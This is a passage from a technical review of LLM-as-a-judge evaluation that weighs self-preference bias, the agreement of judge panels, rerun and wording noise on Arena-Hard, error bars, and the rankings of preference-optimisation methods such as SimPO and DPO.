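| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Yi's judge scored Yi's answers slightly below even, but the other judges scored them much lower. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for human votes on a subset of the pairs, the self-preference did not shrink.

Familiarity may explain part of this preference. The judges assigned higher probabilities to text from their own model family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The average of 6.7 points may also understate their preference, because they reversed their choice on 55% of pairs after the answers switched order, and each reversal counted as a tie. The models date from 2024 and ran in compressed form, so these figures may not apply to current judges.

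Other researchers have tried different ways to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) compares a judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model that allows for humans and language models using a rating scale differently. Judges often choose badly on questions they cannot answer themselves, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a judge wrongly picks its own answer more often than it wrongly picks another model's. Only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this check.

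In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that more capable models often showed more self-preference. The bias may be weaker on some tasks. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges only slightly favoured stories written by models from their own family.

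*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human voters. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, including some with their own answers, and preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did. The 70% is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, a judge with that bias would choose them 68% of the time. In their summary of the analysis, Han and Kim add that most of the judges also favoured closely related models. The analysis covers single verdicts and does not report how the bias changed the ranking.

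### Checking a result with a second judge

If judges have different biases, a result two of them share should be more reliable. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, one low-cost judge from each company. They used the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically significant human preference, and counted a judge's result as a conclusion only if it was also significant.

| Judges | Conclusions reached | Matched the voters | Share correct |
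|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| Luna | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Luna and Flash-Lite agree | 8 | 7 | 88% |

On average, the share of correct conclusions rose from 80% with one judge to 90% when two agreed. The whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite produced the same conclusions, including the same wrong one, so checking one against the other changed nothing.

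Checking Haiku against Luna discarded 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one. The check would have helped an evaluator who started with Luna, because it removed six of Luna's seven errors. But without human votes, an evaluator who sees two judges disagree cannot tell which is the poor one.

This finding depends heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off. Han and Kim can't say whether the model or that setting caused its poor results. They did not test agreement between larger models from different companies. They had also registered a sixth judge, an open model. They dropped it after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, because they had not opened the hosting account it required. It would have been the fourth low-cost judge and could have changed the average gain.

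### Why a panel may not beat its best member

A majority vote of all five judges reversed four pairs of models relative to the human ranking (τ = 0.778), while Haiku and Flash-Lite each reversed two on their own. Voting helps most when judges are similarly accurate and make independent errors. If three independent judges were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 78% of the time. If all three made the same errors, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

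Neither condition held here. Three of the five judges were clearly less aligned with the voters than the other two, and those three all favoured Anthropic's systems, so the majority verdict could have the same bias. The low-cost judges also often made the same errors. When Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

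A panel's result also depends on which judges are on it. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix of model families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) fits a pairwise model to verdicts from 20 judges of varied size and quality and allows for systematic differences between them.

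Panels are more clearly useful when the choice of a single judge would otherwise be arbitrary. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models score one another's answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions, as well as their own. The judges gave scores from 1 to 10 instead of pairwise verdicts:

| Model scored | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
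|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude each came first with at least one judge. Their average scores were within 0.14 points of one another, so a small shift in scores could change which came first. Four of the five judges ranked Llama fourth and Qwen last. The fifth, Qwen, tied itself for first. This could be self-preference, but Qwen scored all five models within 0.15 points of one another, so it may also have been unable to tell good answers from poor ones.

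Some judges were stricter with some models than with others. For example, GPT was stricter with Llama and Qwen. Using more judges can remove this kind of difference, but using more questions doesn't.

Scoring every answer with every judge multiplies the number of judge calls, so Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judge calls per question, one randomly chosen judge picked a different winner than the full panel did 51% of the time. With the same number of calls, rotation reduced this to 20%, and having all five judges score a single answer reduced it to 27%. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the judges disagreed less, and four of the five produced the same ranking.

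These figures measure how well each method reproduces the panel's average, not whether the panel is right. Any bias that all five judges share would remain in that average.

### Are human votes the right standard?

A judge that disagrees with a Chatbot Arena vote may not be wrong, because each of Han and Kim's battles has only one visitor's vote, and that visitor may have had unusual taste or read carelessly. When three judges all disagree with the vote, they may share a bias, or the voter may be the exception. Voters probably caused some of the overlap in the judges' disagreements, because combining about 120 votes per pair left the low-cost judges with only one shared wrong conclusion among 23.

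The same problem appears in Arena's analysis, where the voter agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve chose the same answer. Two humans on MT-Bench agreed with each other 81% of the time, although they were experts and the pairs they judged included some very weak models.

Averaging more votes removes noise, but the result still measures preference rather than correctness. A voter may prefer a clear, friendly answer that contains an error. Han and Kim suggest this as one possible reason Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than Haiku did, since larger models may give more weight to accuracy, but they can't test this with their data. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that adjusts human preferences to account for factual accuracy.

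Expert votes are a better standard for specialist work, but they can vary too. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 professionals. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs under three sets of instructions. The three judges' rankings of the 16 models had Spearman correlations of between 0.04 and 0.63 with the professionals' rankings. The professionals had no strong favourite. The top model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time, which makes any ranking hard to reproduce. Professionals in Australia and Britain tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States preferred o3.

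Agreement between judges can't replace a human check. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026), two models scored documents and web pages from their appearance, and their scores correlated at 0.87. People also scored 24 of these items, and their scores correlated with the main judge's at −0.26. With so few items, the true correlation could be slightly positive, but it is unlikely to be near 0.87. On 24 text items, the same judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.79.

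*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language generation papers which found that fewer than 8% of studies with a model judge explicitly validated it against humans. An evaluator who wants to predict Chatbot Arena votes can also train a judge on them. Arena reports that a reward model trained on millions of its votes predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models.

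For other tasks, Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human votes to choose the judge. More votes are needed when the candidate judges match human votes at similar rates. Flash-Lite matched 70% of decided votes and Luna matched 54%. About 130 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, treating the two judges' results as independent. Detecting the difference between Haiku's 69% and Opus's 63% would take about 900.

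## Repeating and rewording one judge on Arena-Hard

A judge's verdicts may change when its instructions are reworded, or when the same instructions are run again. Yorke measured both effects in the comparison of GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini described earlier. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Yorke ran the default set three times and each of the other seven twice, all on one day in October 2026.

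### An unchanged rerun

Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most probable next token. The model can still give different outputs for identical inputs. Other users' requests can affect how a hosted model rounds its calculations, and a tiny rounding difference may change which token it chooses when two are almost equally probable. Ayyagari lists this among the likely causes of the varying outputs, but neither study tested it.

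Yorke coded each verdict from −2 (o3-mini much better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini much better) and averaged each prompt's scores across the two answer orders. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, zero is a tie and a negative average is a loss. The overall score is 50 plus 25 times the mean of these averages over all prompts.

The three default runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. The setup's test–retest disagreement was 21.2%, the average share of prompts on which the outcomes of two of these runs differed. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The rest moved into or out of a tie, and most were close calls. Where a separate run had ended in a tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% where that run had shown a strong preference.

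The average moved so little because the 105 changes between the first two runs went almost equally in both directions. A prompt that moves one step on Yorke's scale changes the score by 25/500, or 0.05 points. If all 105 had moved one step in the same direction, the score would have changed by about five points. If each had moved one step in a random direction, the typical change would have been √105 × 0.05, or about half a point. The actual rise was 1.2 points, which also includes changes in how strongly the judge preferred an answer. This rise moved GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th of 28 models, and it returned to 11th in the third run.

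### Changing the instructions

The eight sets differ in three ways. Under Arena-Hard's default criteria, the judge must write its own answer first, correct any mistakes, and consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The alternative criteria put accuracy first and don't require the judge to write its own answer. Some sets require the judge to explain its verdict, and the others require only the label. Some also include a sentence saying that the prompt comes from a coding task, which is wrong for the 247 maths prompts.

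| Instructions | Average score | Ties | Outcomes changed by a rerun | Outcomes changed from default | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | 18.5% | 21.2% | – | – |
| Default, coding description | 53.87 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Label only | 49.36 | 43.5% | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 |
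| Label only, coding description | 49.92 | 41.0% | 7.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | 52.7% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | 49.74 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 44.3% | 32.0 |

The last column shows the changes that remain after subtracting those expected from rerunning alone. For the label-only set, test–retest disagreement for the two setups averages (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 13.4%, which leaves an excess of 28.2 points.

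Asking for the label alone lowered the score by 4.09 points, mainly by creating ties. Of all prompts, 31.4% became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched winners. The missing explanation may not be the cause, because this set also leaves out the instructions to write an answer and correct mistakes. The label-only sets were also the most repeatable, but that doesn't make them better, since a judge that declared a tie on every prompt would be perfectly repeatable too.

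The accuracy-first criteria changed more than a quarter of the outcomes but moved the score by half a point, within the margin of error. The coding description had a smaller effect, and most of it came from the maths prompts. On the coding prompts, where the description was true, the excess was 2.2 points and its 95% interval included zero.

A small excess can hide a larger shift in the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge never declares a tie, and picks system A on a share p of runs under one set of instructions and a share q under another. Two runs with different instructions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average disagreement between reruns is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

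excess = (p − q)²

If the new instructions raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the excess is only four points. An overall excess of about four points could therefore mean that the judge completely reversed its choice on 4% of prompts, or that A's chance of winning shifted by 20 points on every prompt.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found the same problem when they tested 25 judges with pairs of closely matched instructions. When rating the coherence of summaries, Llama 3 8B always agreed with itself on repeats, and its ratings matched across two wordings 66.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 67.0% of repeats, and its ratings matched across wordings 61.6% of the time. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a wording effect of 33.2 points for Llama and 5.4 for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek was less consistent on both measures.

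Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 would fail that test under Yorke's default instructions, where it agreed with itself 78.8% of the time. On Bellibatlu and colleagues' pairwise task, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 4.5 points, ranging from 0 to 13.1 among the judges that passed. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same company, they could not establish that the average loss was above two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

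Wording can also change the overall score substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge then classified six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. The models' rankings varied less, with an average τ of 0.89, or less than one reversal among the 15 pairs. Zhang did not repeat the runs, but test–retest variation would be unlikely to produce a range of 24 points.

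In another non-pairwise test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark answers as correct or incorrect. More detailed instructions hardly affected accuracy, but they reduced the share of errors that involved accepting a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points.

### Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini

Yorke had also tried other judges under the default instructions in May 2026. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes, but the changes almost cancelled out, so the score moved by only 0.18 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed slightly fewer outcomes, 35.0%, but lowered the score by 3.97 points because its changes favoured o3-mini.

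These results are less certain than the October ones because Yorke ran each new judge only once. GPT-4.1's outcomes changed on about 19% of the same prompts between May and August, and the figure for Gemini was 19 points higher. Gemini's own test–retest disagreement is unknown, so some of this excess may be random variation. Outcomes switched directly from one winner to the other on 7.9% of prompts with Gemini, compared with 2.0% in GPT-4.1's October reruns, which suggests a real difference between the judges.

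One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could check the answers by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed all three. GPT-4.1 still judged GPT-4.1 mini the clear winner in May, then reversed its verdict in August. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 with the accuracy-first criteria all chose o3-mini's program. A single prompt can't show how often GPT-4.1 prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

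### Ten models, four judges and ten reruns

Ayyagari (September 2026) tested whether rerunning a judge changes a whole ranking. Four judges compared ten models with the usual baselines on Arena-Hard v0.1 and AlpacaEval 2, and scored the models' answers on MT-Bench. Each judge repeated every judgment ten times on the same answers, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval.

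| Judge | Verdicts changed, Arena-Hard | Verdicts changed, AlpacaEval | Average τ between reruns, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 0.92 |

The percentages are averages over all pairs of reruns. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Haiku's rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did not prevent the hosting platform from reusing stored responses.

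The overall ranking from Gemini, the study's main judge, was stable on both pairwise benchmarks. In every rerun, the same model came first and the same models made up the top three and top five, and no model moved from beating the baseline to losing to it. But Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, changed places in four of the ten runs.

The other judges' rankings changed more. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of all pairs of reruns. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, even though only 0.13% of its verdicts changed. Two models were almost level in fifth place, so a few verdicts could decide which one made the top five.

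### Limited prompts and a noisy judge

A ranking that is stable on one set of prompts may not hold on another. To test this, Ayyagari simulated 20,000 new benchmarks by drawing prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and using one of the ten judge runs for each prompt. Ayyagari counted two adjacent models as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations.

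Ten models have nine pairs of neighbours. Between six and seven pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard, depending on the judge, and between two and four on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari then varied the prompts and the judge runs separately:

| Benchmark and judge | Only prompts vary | Only judge runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
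| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. Judge noise alone can leave three or four pairs on Arena-Hard unresolved, but the choice of prompts already leaves most of these unresolved. Even with a perfectly repeatable judge, at least five of the nine pairs would remain unresolved.

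Judge noise adds little to the total standard error because the squares of independent standard errors add. Suppose the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of 2 points and judge noise contributes 0.6, about the spread of Yorke's three default scores. The combined standard error is √(2² + 0.6²), or about 2.09 points.

### Orderings that another judge overturns

Changing the judge altered Ayyagari's rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, two reruns of Gemini ordered about one of the 45 model pairs differently on average. Gemini's ranking differed from Haiku's on about 3 pairs, from Sonnet 4.5's on about 8 and from Sonnet 4.6's on about 13. The judges agreed much more closely on AlpacaEval, where τ was between 0.87 and 0.96.

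The Arena-Hard figures should be read with some caution because a length limit cut off about 13% of the models' answers, and judges may treat unfinished answers differently. All the judges also saw the baseline's answer first, so differences in position bias between judges could affect their rankings.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that one might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. The four that other judges overturned were not all equally fragile:

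| Expected ordering | Result with other judges |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in one of ten runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | Haiku always reversed it; Sonnet 4.5 did so once |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Opus 4.1 | Haiku was split 5–5; both Sonnets reversed it in six of ten runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B | All three Claude judges always reversed it |

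Requiring every run to agree is a strict test. Ten of the 15 orderings hold in most of each judge's runs. The orderings are expectations rather than established facts, so a judge that reverses one may be right. In the last row, Gemini may have favoured its own answers, but the cut-off answers could also explain the result.

### Why the two studies differ

Yorke's rate of 21.2% is more than twice the highest in Ayyagari's pairwise tests. Part of the difference arises because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which produces many close comparisons. Yorke also combined two verdicts per prompt, so a change in either could alter the outcome. Yorke counted a slight preference and a tie as a win, but this matters less, since treating such cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%.

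Yorke suggests the output format may matter most, since the label-only rates of 2.0–7.0% are similar to Ayyagari's. However, Ayyagari's judges also explained their verdicts before giving them, so an explanation alone doesn't make a judge this unstable. Arena-Hard's instruction to write a full answer first might contribute, but the accuracy-first set, which drops that instruction, still had a rate of 19.3%.

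The rankings also differ because Yorke tracked one model among close neighbours, while Ayyagari reranked only ten models, from leading systems to much weaker ones. A change of one point could move Yorke's model several places. The gaps between Ayyagari's models were often too large for judge noise to change their order, but the closely matched Llama models still changed places. Neither study shows that rankings are stable or unstable in general, because the result depends on how close the models are.

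### What a rerun can reveal

Rerunning a judge on the same prompts and answers shows how much its verdicts vary, but not whether they are correct or unbiased. Norman and colleagues repeated judgments with 16 judges at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias, with its choices 19 points away from an even split between the first and second answers.

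Repeating a comparison is most useful when the individual verdict matters, for example as a training label. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. Even a stable majority can depend on the prompt's wording. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

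### What error bars should cover

A leaderboard is usually meant to show how models would compare on similar prompts, not just on the ones in the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains why reruns can't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose two models score 50 and 52 on 100 true–false questions, and each gives the same answers every time it is run. Every rerun would reproduce the two-point gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it, because the standard error of each score is about five points.

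Error bars should therefore cover the choice of prompts as well as judge noise. To compare two models, an evaluator should calculate the difference between them on each prompt and resample the prompts. Separate error bars for each model don't account for how both may do well on the same easy prompts, so they can make a clear difference look uncertain.

A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. Yorke and Ayyagari kept the answers fixed, which isolates the judge but leaves out this source of error. In Wang's analysis of benchmarks with checkable answers, variation between a model's own answers usually added more uncertainty to a comparison than the choice of questions did. This may not hold for pairwise judging, but an evaluator who generates only one answer per prompt can't directly measure how much a model's answers vary.

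Ayyagari recommends at least five judge runs for each published result. Repeated runs would show how noisy the judge is but would hardly make the score more precise. In the earlier example, averaging five runs lowers the combined standard error from 2.09 to 2.02 points. Judging twice as many prompts once each lowers it to 1.48 and takes fewer than half as many judge calls.

Error bars based on one judge and one set of instructions don't cover the effect of changing either. Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternatives in advance, running each twice, and reporting the changes in both scores and individual outcomes. Averaging the alternatives into one score would hide cases where they favour different models.

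## Ranking training methods by win rate: the SimPO comparison

Researchers also use win rates to compare training methods, by training copies of one model in different ways and ranking the results. Preference-optimisation methods such as DPO, R-DPO and SimPO train a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO measures the change in each answer's probability from the starting model, and R-DPO adds a correction for length. SimPO compares the two answers' average log-probability per token without reference to the starting model, and sets a target margin between them.

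Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced the last of these in *SimPO* and compared it with eight other methods. They trained from four models. The two "Base" models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after some training on conversations, and the two "Instruct" models were chat versions that the developers had released. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1.

### DPO, R-DPO and SimPO

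Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score, in that order:

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 / 12.5 / 10.4 | 17.4 / 12.8 / 8.0 | 21.5 / 20.8 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 / 24.9 / 16.3 | 27.3 / 24.5 / 16.1 | 32.1 / 34.8 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 / 15.5 / 15.9 | 17.6 / 14.4 / 17.2 | 22.0 / 20.3 / 23.4 |
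| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 / 37.9 / 32.6 | 41.1 / 37.8 / 33.1 | 44.7 / 40.5 / 33.8 |

SimPO leads both other methods in all 12 comparisons. For every starting model, the order of DPO and R-DPO depends on the measure. On Mistral-Base, R-DPO is ahead on length-controlled win rate and DPO is ahead on Arena-Hard. On Llama-3-Base, the order is reversed on both measures.

Both reversals could be noise. The paper gives standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points for these models' raw win rates on AlpacaEval. If the length-controlled scores are about as uncertain, R-DPO's 2.3-point lead on Mistral-Base is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, and DPO's 0.6-point lead on Llama-3-Base is less than half a standard error. R-DPO's Arena-Hard lead on Llama-3-Base is about one standard error.

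DPO's Arena-Hard lead on Mistral-Base may be partly due to a misprint. The paper's appendix lists R-DPO's score as 9.9 instead of 8.0, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 11.1. Since 8.0 lies outside that interval, 9.9 is probably correct, which would shrink DPO's lead from 2.4 points to 0.5.

SimPO's lead over DPO is better supported. If the scores are treated as independent, the lead exceeds two standard errors in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions are the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score on Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO leads by 2.6 and 1.2 points.

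These errors don't include variation between training runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a small model with DPO five times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on school maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs. Win rates may vary by a different amount, but a gap of one or two points between single training runs is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

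### Nine methods under three measures

The next table uses the appendix figures to compare the rankings of all nine methods, which form 36 pairs. The number of reversed pairs is in brackets. A pair tied on either measure counts as neither agreement nor reversal.

| Starting model | τ, length-controlled and raw | τ, length-controlled and Arena-Hard | τ, raw and Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 0.81 (3) | 0.56 (8) | 0.58 (7) |
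| Mistral-Instruct | 0.28 (12) | −0.14 (20) | 0.58 (7) |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.94 (1) | 0.83 (3) | 0.78 (4) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.78 (4) | 0.78 (4) | 0.89 (2) |

The main table and the appendix also differ on several lower-ranked methods. Using the main table's figures lowers τ between the length-controlled and Arena-Hard rankings to 0.50 on Mistral-Base and 0.72 on Llama-3-Base.

Mistral-Instruct stands out because its length-controlled and Arena-Hard rankings are slightly negatively correlated. CPO, which combines preference training with ordinary training on the preferred answers, ranks eighth of nine on length-controlled win rate, second on raw win rate and first on Arena-Hard, where it beats SimPO by 22.6 to 21.0. No other method beats SimPO on any of the three measures. R-DPO falls from second on length-controlled win rate to last on Arena-Hard, and DPO falls from third to seventh.

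Answer length explains much of this. CPO's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 3,245 characters, by far the longest of the nine, while R-DPO's and DPO's were the shortest at about 1,800. Arena-Hard scores were not adjusted for length, which would help explain why they agree better with the raw win rate. Without CPO, τ between the length-controlled and Arena-Hard rankings is still only 0.04, so CPO accounts for only part of the disagreement.

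Many of the 20 reversals are also between methods with nearly equal scores. The clearest reversal is between R-DPO and CPO. R-DPO leads by 3.5 points after length control, a little under two standard errors, while CPO leads by 6.5 points on Arena-Hard, more than four standard errors.

Only the first column of the table isolates the effect of a single choice, because the raw and length-controlled win rates come from the same answers and verdicts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have different prompts, baselines and scoring rules. Meng and colleagues also generated answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 for AlpacaEval, but at zero for Arena-Hard. Any of these differences could explain why a method's rank changes between the two benchmarks.

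### Two judges on MT-Bench

Meng and colleagues used both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to grade MT-Bench answers. SimPO came first on both Mistral models when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. When GPT-4 was the judge, two methods scored higher than SimPO on Mistral-Base and four did on Mistral-Instruct. Three pairs of methods changed order between the two judges on Mistral-Base and seven did on Mistral-Instruct. Many other pairs were tied because the paper rounds scores to one decimal place.

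On MT-Bench, SimPO was never more than 0.2 points behind the leader, a gap too small to mean much on 80 questions. Meng and colleagues considered the benchmark poor at separating the methods. But an evaluator using only MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge would have had no reason to prefer SimPO.

### Tuning and training data

Meng and colleagues tuned all the methods themselves, including their own, and tried four learning rates for each. The other settings they list allow 12 combinations for SimPO and for R-DPO, but only three for DPO. If they chose among these by benchmark score, SimPO had more chances than DPO to do well by luck. But they chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base using DPO and applied it to every method, which would favour DPO if anything.

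SimPO's advantage depends on its settings. With the target margin set to zero, its length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base fell from 21.5% to 16.8%, below R-DPO's 17.4%. On Mistral-Instruct it fell only from 32.1% to 30.9%, which was still the highest.

Better training data also narrowed the gaps between methods. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with preferred answers chosen by a stronger reward model. On AlpacaEval, DPO and SimPO then had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO led only after length control, by 53.7% to 48.2%, because its answers were shorter (1,777 characters against 2,000). On Arena-Hard, a method called IPO scored slightly higher than SimPO, 36.6% to 36.5%.

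Votes from human users provide some evidence that SimPO improves a model. In September 2024, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, while the original model ranked 36th. These rankings don't show that SimPO is better than DPO, because no version trained with DPO took part.

### The same models with GPT-4.1 as judge

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, took the models that Meng and colleagues had released, generated new answers and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The baselines stayed the same. Each cell gives the original AlpacaEval score followed by the new one:

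| Starting model and measure | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, length-controlled | 15.1 → 5.1 | 17.4 → 6.0 | 21.5 → 4.3 |
| Mistral-Base, raw | 12.5 → 4.7 | 12.8 → 4.6 | 20.8 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3-Base, length-controlled | 18.2 → 9.4 | 17.6 → 6.9 | 22.0 → 6.8 |
| Llama-3-Base, raw | 15.5 → 16.8 | 14.4 → 11.1 | 20.3 → 14.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, length-controlled | 40.3 → 19.5 | – | 44.7 → 24.7 |
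| Llama-3-Instruct, raw | 37.9 → 20.3 | – | 40.5 → 22.7 |

SimPO lost its lead in length-controlled win rate on both Base models. On Mistral-Base it fell from first to seventh of the eight original methods that Pang and colleagues included. On Llama-3-Instruct it kept about the same lead over DPO as before.

The new Mistral-Base scores are hard to rank because they are so low. All eight methods have length-controlled win rates between 4.0% and 6.1%, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, SimPO's original 6.4-point lead over DPO would shrink to about two points at win rates this low. SimPO instead scored 0.8 points below DPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

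On Mistral-Base, changing the judge altered the Arena-Hard ranking less than the length-controlled ranking. Of the 15 pairs formed by six methods (DPO, R-DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO), the new judge reversed one on Arena-Hard and nine in the length-controlled ranking. On Llama-3-Base, it reversed three pairs in each ranking. On Arena-Hard, SimPO stayed first of the six on Mistral-Base and was within half a point of IPO and DPO on Llama-3-Base.

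Pang and colleagues give two Arena-Hard win rates for each model without clearly labelling how they differ. Their caption defines a win rate that includes half of the ties, so the higher figure probably counts each tie as half a win and the lower one counts only wins. On Llama-3-Base, DPO leads SimPO by 20.4 to 20.2 on the lower figure, but SimPO leads by 32.5 to 31.2 on the higher one.

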